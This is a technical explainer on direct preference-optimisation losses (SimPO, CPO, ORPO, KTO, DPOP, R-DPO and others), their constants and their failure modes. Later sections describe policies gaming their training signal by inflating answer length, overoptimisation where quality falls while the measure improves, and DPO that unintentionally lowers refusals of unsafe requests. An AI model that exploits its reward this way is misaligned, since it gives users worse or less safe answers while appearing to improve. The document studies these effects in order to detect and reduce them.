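The margin γ replaces the term βD_ref in DPO. Meng and colleagues borrow it from classification, where a larger margin between two classes tends to improve a model's performance on new data. The margin determines how large the average gap d must be before a pair's weight falls to half its maximum, which happens at d = γ/β. With β at 2 and γ at 1, this gap is 0.5, which makes a typical token of the chosen response about 65% more probable than a typical token of the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows beyond this point, whereas IPO would pull the gap back to its target.

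As γ increased, the model ranked a steadily larger share of held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell, and the chosen responses became less probable. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor guide for choosing γ, and a developer has to generate answers and have them judged. Setting γ to zero lowered the win rate by 4.7 points in the Base setting and by 1.2 points in the Instruct setting. The Instruct difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.4 that Meng and colleagues report for that score.

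The values they settled on differ a good deal. "Llama-3" here is Meta's 8-billion-parameter model.

| Starting model | β | γ | Average gap γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, pairs relabelled by a stronger reward model | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |

Meng and colleagues generally recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5, yet two of the first four values of γ fall outside that range. The similar values of β in those rows show little, because the search included only 2.0 and 2.5. Meng and colleagues later found that a β of 10 worked better in some settings, including Llama-3-Instruct. They list the need to tune γ by hand as a limitation.

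SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on length-controlled win rate across the four original settings. But at each learning rate, the search covered twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO and three values of β for DPO, which gave SimPO more chances of a lucky run.

### One preference pair under DPO and SimPO

In this example, the chosen response has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −220 under the reference model, and the rejected response has 160 tokens and a log-probability of −200. The table shows the pair at the start of training, after a small change and after a large one. DPO uses a β of 0.1, and SimPO uses a β of 2 and a γ of 1.

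| | Start | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen | −220 | −218 | −190 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −200 | −203 | −232 |
| DPO: βΔ | 0 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| DPO: loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.002 |
| DPO: weight of the pair | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.002 |
| Average per token, chosen | −1.10 | −1.09 | −0.95 |
| Average per token, rejected | −1.25 | −1.27 | −1.45 |
| SimPO: βd − γ | −0.70 | −0.64 | 0 |
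| SimPO: loss | 1.103 | 1.065 | 0.693 |
| SimPO: weight of the pair | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The starting model gives the rejected response a higher total log-probability, but favours the chosen one by 0.15 per token. After the small change, the pair's weight has fallen by a quarter under DPO and barely at all under SimPO. By the last column, the pair has almost no influence under DPO. Under SimPO, it has only just reached the margin and still has half of the maximum weight.

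SimPO's β is larger than DPO's mostly because SimPO averages the log-probability over tokens, while DPO sums it. For a 200-token response, SimPO's β of 2 multiplies the summed log-probability by 2/200, or 0.01, whereas DPO's β of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.1, ten times as much. The conversion depends on length. A SimPO β of 2 corresponds to 0.021 on the summed scale at the average of about 95 tokens that Cui and colleagues report for Anthropic's helpfulness data, and to 0.0066 at UltraFeedback's 305 tokens. Averaging should therefore make β less dependent on a dataset's response length, though γ and the learning rate still need tuning.

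### Length normalisation with the reference model kept

A developer can average over tokens and still keep the reference model. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, call the result LN-DPO, and Meng and colleagues tested the same loss at about the same time. It divides each log-ratio by the length of its response:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) × log(π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − (β/|y_r|) × log(π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)) )

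The reason Ahrabian and colleagues give is that log-ratios vary more for long responses, even after the reference model has corrected for the average effect of length. The loss has one constant, β, for which they tried values from 1.0 to 3.5.

Grouping the terms by model shows how it relates to SimPO. If d_ref is the average gap under the reference model, the LN-DPO loss is

L = −log σ(βd − βd_ref)

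This is SimPO with a margin of βd_ref in place of γ, so the margin differs from pair to pair. In the worked example d_ref is 0.15, and with β at 2 the margin is 0.3, well below the fixed 1. (The formula for this margin in the paper leaves out the factor β.)

The varying margin is larger for pairs that the reference model ranks correctly by a wide gap. Ahrabian and colleagues expect this to reduce overfitting and sensitivity to wrong labels, because training pushes less hard on pairs that the reference model barely separates or ranks contrary to the label. That helps only if the reference model is right about those pairs. If the labels are meant to correct a fault in the reference model, the margin is negative on the pairs that show it, and the loss corrects the fault less strongly, as in DPO.

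Meng and colleagues found that adding length normalisation to DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% in the Mistral-Base setting, close to SimPO's 21.5%, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% in the Mistral-Instruct setting. They point out that the Base data has a strong length bias, while chosen and rejected responses in the Instruct data have similar lengths. Adding a fixed margin γ to ordinary DPO had no effect in the Base setting and lowered the win rate by 3.8 points in the Instruct setting, perhaps because DPO already has a margin for each pair.

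Much of SimPO's advantage in the Base setting thus seems to come from averaging over tokens, which a developer can do without giving up the reference model or tuning a margin.

### Adding a supervised term

Removing the reference model also removes DPO's implicit KL penalty. Some methods compensate by adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which raises the probability of preferred responses while the preference term widens the gap between preferred and rejected ones.

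The oldest of these, SLiC-HF, appeared in the same month as DPO. SLiC stands for sequence likelihood calibration, and Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted it to human feedback. The loss is

L = max(0, δ − D) − λ log π(y_target | x)

The first term is a hinge. It falls linearly until the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by δ, then stays at zero. Zhao and colleagues used a δ of 1.0, so a pair stops contributing once the chosen response is e^1, or about 2.7, times as probable as the rejected one. Since D is a sum over tokens, this margin is much easier to reach with a long response than with a short one. The second term, with weight λ, trains the model to imitate a target response, either a human-written one or the best of the model's own samples. Zhao and colleagues chose it over a KL penalty because it does not require a second copy of the model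 and because an earlier study of SLiC had found that the two performed about equally well.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts with a 770-million-parameter model. Initially, a ranking model preferred 45% of its summaries to the human-written ones. Training directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries raised this share to 83%, but the summaries kept getting longer during training, and they had to use the ranking model to choose a stopping point. When they instead built pairs from the model's own samples, training converged and the share reached 86%. Human raters also preferred these summaries to those of a 6-billion-parameter RLHF model, by 66% to 34%, although the advantage largely disappeared at equal length.

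Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) for machine translation. Their paper, *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reports that human reference translations are often worse than those of strong models. In one example, the human translator left the abbreviation "CEP" unexplained, while two models wrote out "Provisional Electoral Council". Training a model to imitate such references limits how good it can become and does not teach it to avoid translations that are nearly right.

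Xu and colleagues start from DPO and replace the reference model with one that gives every response the same probability. D_ref is then zero for every pair. Adding a supervised term on the chosen response gives

L = −log σ(βD) − log π(y_c | x)

The CPO paper proves that its preference term is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the DPO loss with an ideal reference model whose distribution exactly matches that of the preferred responses. DPO normally uses the starting model as its reference, so the proof doesn't show that CPO approximates DPO in practice. CPO keeps DPO's default β of 0.1. The original loss has no explicit weight on the supervised term, but Meng and colleagues add a weight λ and set it to 1. The formula sums the supervised term over tokens, whereas SFT code often averages it, which divides its effect on a 200-token response by 200.

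CPO raised a 13-billion-parameter translation model's automatic quality score from 82.7 to 85.7 when translating out of English. On the same data, DPO lowered the score to 82.1 and supervised fine-tuning on the preferred translations lowered it to 82.4. The same scoring model was used to help choose the training pairs, but four bilingual raters also rated CPO's translations from Chinese higher, at an average of 5.16 out of 6 against 4.86 for the starting model. Removing either term from CPO made it worse. Adding the supervised term to DPO also improved it significantly, so CPO's gain over plain DPO may come more from that term than from removing the reference model.

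CPO uses neither a reference model nor length normalisation, so little in its objective limits the length of answers. Meng and colleagues found that CPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about 48% longer than SimPO's in the Mistral-Instruct setting, but slightly shorter in the Mistral-Base setting.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) goes further and merges SFT and preference training into one stage. Before proposing it, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on only the chosen responses in Anthropic-HH. The rejected responses became more probable too, at about the same rate, because both kinds are plausible chat answers. ORPO therefore adds a mild penalty on the rejected response to ordinary fine-tuning:

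L = −log P(y_c) − λ log σ( log odds(y_c) − log odds(y_r) )

ORPO defines P(y) as the exponential of the average log-probability per token, and odds(y) as P(y) / (1 − P(y)). *RainbowPO* points out that this makes ORPO related to CPO, but with built-in length normalisation and odds in place of probabilities.

For the pair in the worked example, P is 0.333 for the chosen response and 0.287 for the rejected one. The log of their ratio is 0.15, while the log odds ratio is 0.22. Odds exaggerate differences in probability, so the sigmoid reaches the same value with a smaller separation between the two responses. Hong and colleagues want this smaller separation because a model that has not yet learnt to chat can degenerate if training suppresses the rejected response too hard. When they used the plain probability ratio instead, the rejected responses' log-probabilities dropped much faster.

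The constant λ sets the weight of ORPO's preference term. At the start of training, the supervised term raises the chosen response's average log-probability with a gradient of 1. With λ at 0.1, the preference term adds 0.07 to that gradient and lowers the rejected response's average log-probability with a gradient of 0.06. With λ at 1, these values are 0.67 and 0.63. This fits what Hong and colleagues observed in a Mistral model. At 0.1, the rejected responses did not become less probable. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less probable, and at 1.0 both became less probable. On MT-Bench, a λ of 1.0 gave worse results than 0.1 in mathematics, reasoning and extracting information, but better results in role-play and the humanities.

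Hong and colleagues used a λ of 0.25, 0.2 or 0.1, depending on the model, although they state in their appendix that ORPO "does not require any special hyperparameter".

Hong and colleagues' comparison of ORPO with DPO is hard to rely on. A 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 6.35% on AlpacaEval 2 with ORPO and 0.78% with SFT followed by DPO, but the DPO runs used a learning rate of 0.000005, ten times the usual default for DPO on larger models. Meng and colleagues tuned both methods and found that ORPO scored 0.4 to 11.8 points below DPO across their four settings. They also got better results by running ORPO after SFT than from the raw model, which weakens the case for training in a single stage. However, their highest learning rate was 0.000001, an eighth of the one Hong and colleagues had used for ORPO.

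### Learning from single labelled responses

Chat users may press thumbs up or thumbs down, but they rarely compare two answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which can learn from such labels because each example is one response marked desirable or undesirable. A preference pair can also supply two examples, one desirable and one undesirable.

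Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to some reference point, respond less and less to each further unit of gain or loss, and feel losses more strongly than gains. KTO builds a loss of this shape. If r is the log-ratio of a response and z₀ is the reference point, the loss for one example is

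desirable: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

undesirable: λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)))

Training therefore pushes the log-ratios of desirable responses above z₀ and those of undesirable ones below it. (The KTO formula in the SimPO paper has a reversed sign on the undesirable term, which would push those responses up.)

In principle, z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, so a desirable response counts as a gain only if its log-ratio is above the average for the policy's own responses. If training raises the response's log-ratio only by raising the log-ratios of all the policy's responses, z₀ rises too and the loss does not change.

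Sampling fresh responses to compute z₀ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from each small batch. They pair each prompt with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched responses, and replace a negative average with zero. If the mismatched log-ratios in a batch of four are 1.0, −0.5, 2.0 and 0.5, z₀ is 0.75. With β at 0.1 and both weights at 1, a desirable response with a log-ratio of 5 then has a loss of 0.40, and an undesirable one with a log-ratio of −3 has a loss of 0.41. The estimate requires an extra forward pass, but training does not backpropagate through it. When SFT has already covered the desirable responses, z₀ stays near zero, and a developer can set it to zero and skip the calculation.

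KTO also gives almost no weight to examples that the model gets badly wrong, whereas DPO gives such pairs nearly full weight. KTO's gradient is proportional to σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)), where u is β(r − z₀). This product is 0.25 when u is 0 but only 0.007 when u is 5 or −5. KTO's weighting is better if the badly misjudged examples are mislabelled, and DPO's is better if they are correctly labelled but hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes over the data when KTO underfits.

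Real feedback seldom has equal numbers of good and bad examples. With n_D desirable and n_U undesirable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that keep

(λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U)

between 1 and 1.5. For 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable responses, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They found this range by experiment, and they suggest a ratio below 1 where avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic text. To test the rule, they discarded 90% of the desirable examples for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and set λ_D to 13.33. The result still beat DPO trained on the full data, according to GPT-4. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, describes the method as robust to label imbalance. In this experiment, that robustness depended on resetting the weights.

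β defaults to 0.1 and both weights to 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a β between 0.01 and 0.1 for a model that has already had fine-tuning on the same data, and up to 0.5 for a strong chat model. The choice affects different skills differently. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 53.5% to 45.0%, but hardly changed the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Halving λ_D lowered that reasoning score from 52.6% to 30.5%.

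DPO scored 40.0% on GSM8K in the same experiment. KTO reached 50.0% even when it was trained on only one response from each pair, so its advantage does not depend on having twice as many examples. But Meng and colleagues found that KTO scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their settings. The two tests measure different things, and the learning rates may also have contributed to the disagreement. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO works best at two to ten times DPO's learning rate and recommend 0.000005, five times the highest value that Meng and colleagues tried.

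### What the reference model costs and what it protects

Estimates of the saving from removing the reference model vary widely. Xu and colleagues write that DPO needs twice the memory and processing time. Hong and colleagues count half as many forward passes for ORPO, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates a memory saving of 70 to 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. Meng and colleagues measured the saving with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs. SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory per GPU than a standard DPO implementation.

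The measured savings are modest because a frozen model needs no gradients and none of Adam's running averages. In a common set-up, the model being trained takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter and a frozen copy takes two, so removing the copy saves about 11%, before counting intermediate results. A backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes roughly as long as two forward passes. For each pair, DPO does the equivalent of six forward passes through the model being trained and two through the reference model, so dropping the reference model saves at most a quarter of the computing time.

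Even this saving shrinks if the developer computes the reference log-probabilities in advance, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO can then use as little memory as SimPO. In a sweep over β, the developer can reuse those log-probabilities for every run that starts from the same model and uses the same data. Developers who train only a small set of added weights, as Xu and colleagues did, don't need a second full model either, because the trained model and the reference model can share the frozen network.

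When people like two responses equally, DPO's optimum leaves D at D_ref, so the reference model preserves the starting model's relative probabilities for them. SimPO's optimum for the same pair is d = 0, so training pushes the two responses towards the same average log-probability, however likely each was under the starting model. The starting model then matters only as the point where training begins, and a low learning rate and a short run have to keep the model close to it in place of the KL penalty.

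Meng and colleagues rely on both, and they found the KL divergence after SimPO reasonably small. In their later runs, the results for Llama-3-Instruct depended heavily on the learning rate. A rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ gave a length-controlled win rate of 38.8% and left the GSM8K score almost unchanged, at 77.9%. A rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ raised the win rate to 53.7% but cut the GSM8K score to 57.4%. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model showed no such loss at similar rates.

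A reference model may not have prevented the damage. In a comparison on the same Llama model with a different version of the test, GSM8K fell from 68.7% to 55.7% with SimPO and to 54.5% with DPO. SLiC, CPO and ORPO, which include a supervised term, all kept it above 66%. This suggests that the supervised term protects this skill better than the reference model, but KTO also reached 66.4% without such a term. Adding a supervised term to SimPO brought GSM8K back to 64.1% but reduced the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. The reference model did seem to help in the Llama-3-Base setting, where SimPO lost about 15 points on GSM8K and DPO lost about 8.

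*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a model trained without a reference model is freer to drift or collapse, particularly under aggressive training. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend LN-DPO over SimPO where drift would be harmful, though in their sweep the best SimPO model stayed closer to its starting point than the best DPO model did.

The table below lists the constants in each loss. Values of β are comparable only among losses that sum log-probabilities, which mostly use 0.01 to 0.5, or among losses that average them, which use 1 to 10.

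| Method | Constants | Published values | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β | 0.1 | Yes |
| IPO | β | No settled default; Meng and colleagues tried 0.01 to 1.0 | Yes |
| LN-DPO | β | Ahrabian and colleagues tried 1.0 to 3.5 | Yes |
| KTO | β, λ_D, λ_U | β 0.1; both weights 1 for balanced data | Yes |
| SimPO | β, γ | β 2.0 to 2.5 and γ 0.3 to 1.6; in one case 10 and 3 | No |
| SLiC-HF | δ, λ | δ 1.0; Meng and colleagues tried λ from 0.1 to 10 | No |
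| CPO | β, λ | β 0.1, λ 1 | No |
| ORPO | λ | 0.1 to 0.25 | No |

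## What goes wrong during training

The constants in these losses matter because preference training tends to go wrong in a few recurring ways that the loss curve doesn't show. Chosen responses can lose probability along with the rejected ones, answers can grow much longer, and quality can start to fall while the loss is still improving.

### Chosen responses that lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap Δ, which can widen in more than one way. The table compares two policies that training might produce, using the pair from the previous section and β = 0.1.

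| | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen | −220 | −215 | −240 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −200 | −205 | −230 |
| Gap Δ | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

A developer would expect policy A. Policy B has the same loss, but it has made both responses in the pair far less probable. Since probabilities add up to 1, policy B must have made other responses more probable, and the pair contains no information about whether those responses are good.

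Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it.

The gradient shows when it happens. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A small step of plain gradient descent moves the parameters along g_c − g_r. Apart from a shared positive factor, the log-probabilities then change by

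chosen: ‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r

rejected: g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖²

The dot product g_c·g_r measures how much a step that raises one response also raises the other. The gap between the responses always widens, because the change in the chosen response minus the change in the rejected one is ‖g_c − g_r‖². But the chosen response falls whenever the dot product exceeds ‖g_c‖². For example, if g_c has length 1, g_r has length 2 and their dot product is 1.6, the chosen response changes by −0.6 and the rejected one by −2.4.

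Displacement requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be larger. Responses that share many tokens often meet the first condition, since a step that makes "the answer is 13" less probable also affects "the answer is 12". The second condition depends on how probable the tokens are, because improbable tokens tend to have larger gradients than tokens the model is nearly sure of. The usual recipe therefore pushes pairs towards displacement, since SFT makes the chosen responses probable and DPO makes the rejected ones improbable. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same expansion to trace where the rejected response's lost probability goes. It may go to the chosen response or to a third one, depending on their starting probabilities and how similar their gradients are.

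(A 2026 overview, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), attributes displacement to a larger derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's log-probability. In DPO the two derivatives with respect to log-probabilities are equal and opposite. The asymmetry exists only for the probabilities themselves.)

### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues began with a simple case, training on one prompt whose two answers were single tokens. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as little as 0.03. This was harmless because the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. Displacement can therefore occur without long responses or conflicting examples.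 IPO gave similar results.

One proposed explanation is geometric. A model represents each token as a vector, and training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves it along the difference between the two vectors. The negative meaning they share largely cancels out, and the remainder may point towards tokens that have little to do with "No" or that mean the opposite.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden states, the vectors that the network computes before predicting each token. With h_c and h_r as the sums of these vectors over the chosen and the rejected response, the score is

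h_c·h_r − ‖h_c‖²

This score applies the condition from the gradient to hidden states instead of gradients, and computing it takes only one forward pass over the dataset. When models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with low, middling and high scores, the chosen responses gained probability at low scores and lost more of it as scores rose. The number of edits that turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as the warning sign, did not predict displacement. Displacement thus depends on how similarly the model represents the two responses, and shared tokens are only a rough guide to it. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that one training step on a pair also raises the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one and hardly affects unrelated ones.

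The most worrying result is that DPO training meant to increase refusals of unsafe requests can reduce them. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to each unsafe request, then used DPO to favour refusals. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so a general reward model picked the preferred one. Training lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for the Llama 3 model and from 80.5% to 54.8% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more than about 15%. Adding a supervised term also prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering to 5% did.

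Displacement is often harmless in ordinary chat training, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that some of it is unavoidable. If the reference model has just been fine-tuned on the chosen responses, their average log-ratio is roughly minus the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy. It starts at zero and can only fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. In their experiments, win rates rose at first while the chosen responses became less probable, and dropped only later.

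### Keeping the chosen response in place

DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty that applies when the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model. With r_c as the chosen response's log-ratio, the loss is

L = −log σ(β × (Δ − λ × max(0, −r_c)))

Policy A in the table has a positive r_c, so its loss stays at 0.313. Policy B has an r_c of −20, so with λ at 1, the term in brackets drops from 10 to −10 and the loss rises to 1.313. While r_c is negative, the penalty also multiplies the chosen response's part of the gradient by 1 + λ. In the example with a dot product of 1.6, any λ above 0.6 makes the chosen response more likely.

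The supervised terms in CPO and SLiC-HF have a similar effect, but they keep pulling towards the target response even when it is already more probable than under the reference model. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, object that such additions can work against the aim of preference training. They trace the problem to a missing part of the DPO loss. With u = βΔ, the loss for one pair can be split as

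−log σ(u) = −u/2 + K(u) + log 2

where K(u) is the KL divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability σ(u). The term −u/2 pushes the responses apart and K(u) holds them together. Computed on the labelled pair alone, both depend only on the gap. But K(u) does not use the label, so in principle it can also compare the labelled responses with everything else the model might write. DPO leaves those comparisons out.

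The PRO method restores the comparisons with unlabelled responses, with little computation, by treating all unlabelled responses as one response whose probability is 1 minus that of the labelled responses. When the labelled responses are long, this combined response has a probability close to 1 under both models, so its log-ratio stays close to zero. Comparing policy B's two responses with it adds K(2) + K(3), or about 1.29, before weighting. The same two comparisons add only 0.06 for policy A. At PRO's optimum, a preferred response always gains probability relative to the unlabelled ones.

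In Guo and colleagues' experiments, preferred responses did become more probable under PRO. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with each method at five values of β and reported the best results. PRO's pairwise version reached a length-controlled win rate of 20.2%, against 18.4% for DPO, a difference close to the benchmark's noise. The difference was larger on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions. PRO scored 29.0% there, against 19.2% for DPO.

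PRO adds a constant that must be tuned, α, which sets the strength of the restraining term. An optimum is guaranteed only if α is large enough. In a test on single labelled responses with 99% of the desirable examples removed, raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate from 5.6% to 57.2%, while raising β up to a hundredfold had not helped. SimPER, a later loss with no constants, is claimed to balance the gradients of the two responses instead.

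To detect displacement, a developer has to plot the log-ratios of chosen and rejected responses separately. A chosen curve that dips a little below zero and levels off is normal after SFT on the same responses. If it keeps falling alongside the rejected curve, λ in DPOP or the weight on the supervised term is probably too low. If the weight is too high, the probability of rejected responses stops falling or even rises, as Hong and colleagues saw when ORPO's preference term was weak. In DPO, a higher β or a shorter run limits how far both curves can fall, but the loss has no constant that specifically keeps the chosen response's probability from falling.

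### Why answers grow longer

Human raters lean slightly towards longer answers, and DPO exaggerates this. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) reports that chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic-HH, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. After DPO, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them longer still.

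DPO can make responses longer partly because it sums log-ratios over tokens. Making every token 1% more probable adds about 1 to the log-ratio of a 100-token response and about 3 to that of a 300-token one. If the chosen response is usually longer, a general shift towards long text widens the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios on most pairs, and a model can learn that shift more easily than it can learn what makes an answer good.

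DPO also gives more weight to pairs whose chosen response is longer than the rejected one. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) plots the loss of 1,000 training pairs against their difference in length and finds that the loss is larger when the chosen response is longer. Displacement might explain this. If training lowers every token's log-probability by 0.05, the log-probability of a 300-token chosen response falls by 15 and that of a 200-token rejected response falls by 10. The difference between these changes is −5, so the pair has a high loss and a large weight.

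The rest of the increase in length comes from extrapolation. Park and colleagues treated β times the log-ratio as a reward and checked how well length predicted it. The relation was weak or absent on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance on the policy's own answers. The dataset has few very long answers, so almost no labels mark them as worse. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that smaller models relied on length more than larger ones.

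Answers can also grow longer under losses that don't compare two responses. When Guo and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with KTO on Anthropic-HH, its answers grew from 114 to 236 tokens and its win rate fell by 6.6 points.

### What length penalties achieve

Park and colleagues subtract α|y| from the reward in the RLHF objective, where |y| is the length in tokens, and repeat the DPO derivation. The result, usually called R-DPO, is

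L = −log σ(βΔ + α(|y_c| − |y_r|))

In effect, the loss treats part of the raters' choice as a preference for length, which leaves less for the policy to fit. For a chosen response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 160, an α of 0.01 lowers the pair's initial weight from 0.50 to 0.40. If the lengths are swapped, the weight rises to 0.60.

At the optimum, each extra token multiplies a response's probability by e^(−α/β), so the length penalty α cannot be tuned separately from the KL coefficient β. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.01, a response loses about 10% of its probability for every extra token, before counting its reward. Halving β to 0.05 raises that loss to about 18%.

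On Anthropic-HH with β at 0.1, Park and colleagues compared runs with and without the penalty. Without it, answers nearly doubled in length within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point in the two-epoch run. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily and ended higher, while answers were almost half as long and the KL divergence was less than 40% as large. The paper gives α for the Reddit summaries as 0.05 in one place and as 0.2 and 0.5 in another, so copying its settings takes some care.

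Later tests were less favourable. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tried R-DPO and a simpler length penalty over several rounds of DPO and found that both shortened answers only a little. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset of human judgements that records which of 227 annotators made each one, and trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

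Shorter answers are not always better, so they also checked how accurately each policy predicted annotators' choices on new pairs. The "length gap" below is the accuracy on pairs in which one response is at least 1.5 times as long as the other, minus the accuracy on all other pairs. A large positive gap suggests that the policy relies on length.

| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Length gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Length gap, 8B |
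|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 points | 378 | 9.5 points |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −4.0 points | 317 | −3.8 points |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 points | 383 | 6.1 points |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | 1.9 points | 344 | 3.4 points |

R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the added length, but the negative gap suggests that it overcorrected and favoured short answers. Ferrara and colleagues chose an α of 0.005 because the published 0.02 shortened the small model's answers to 138 tokens, less than half the reference length. Those answers also used more Markdown formatting than DPO's, so the penalty had partly replaced a superficial preference for length with one for formatting. SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses, produced longer answers than DPO.

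BA-DPO replaces the fixed penalty with a bias term learned from the labels together with the policy. It removed about half of the added length. Ferrara and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from the labels how much of a preference shared by all annotators is bias and how much is a real liking for fuller answers. In BA-DPO the developer makes that choice, and the default is to start the bias at zero and the policy at the reference model. Setting a constant like α involves the same judgement, and a sweep scored by a judge that favours long answers will tend to select too low a value.

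Some methods change how the loss counts tokens. Length normalisation is one such change. Another reduces the influence of length on the likelihood, and *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that it makes answers 10% to 40% shorter, with better scores.

The training loss does not show changes in answer length, so a developer has to generate answers during the run and count their tokens. If α is too low, answers get longer early in training, often within the first tenth of an epoch. If α is too high, they become shorter than the reference model's, and their formatting or other features may change too.

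### Quality that rises and then falls

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy keeps improving on its training measure while its real quality declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this in RLHF by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and training a second reward model on its labels. As the policy optimised the second model's score, the gold score could rise and then fall.

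DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether the same thing would happen. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which they call direct alignment algorithms because they train the policy directly on preference data. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with seven values of β for each loss. They scored each run at four points during a single epoch and again at the end, using GPT-4 Turbo to compare the model's summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset.

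With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Runs with a low β, and so a loose constraint, mostly did best after about 25% of the epoch, then got worse while KL divergence kept rising. At the batch size of 128, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. With so few checkpoints, the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later. The standard error of a win rate from 256 posts is about 3 points, so the overall rise and fall is more reliable than any single comparison.

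The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once and moved furthest from its reference model. The largest model deteriorated less. IPO reached lower KL divergences than DPO or SLiC at the same β, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. This supports the argument by Azar and colleagues, who had tested it only on toy problems, that a fixed target limits how far a policy moves.

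Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in quality is

R = d × (a − b log d)

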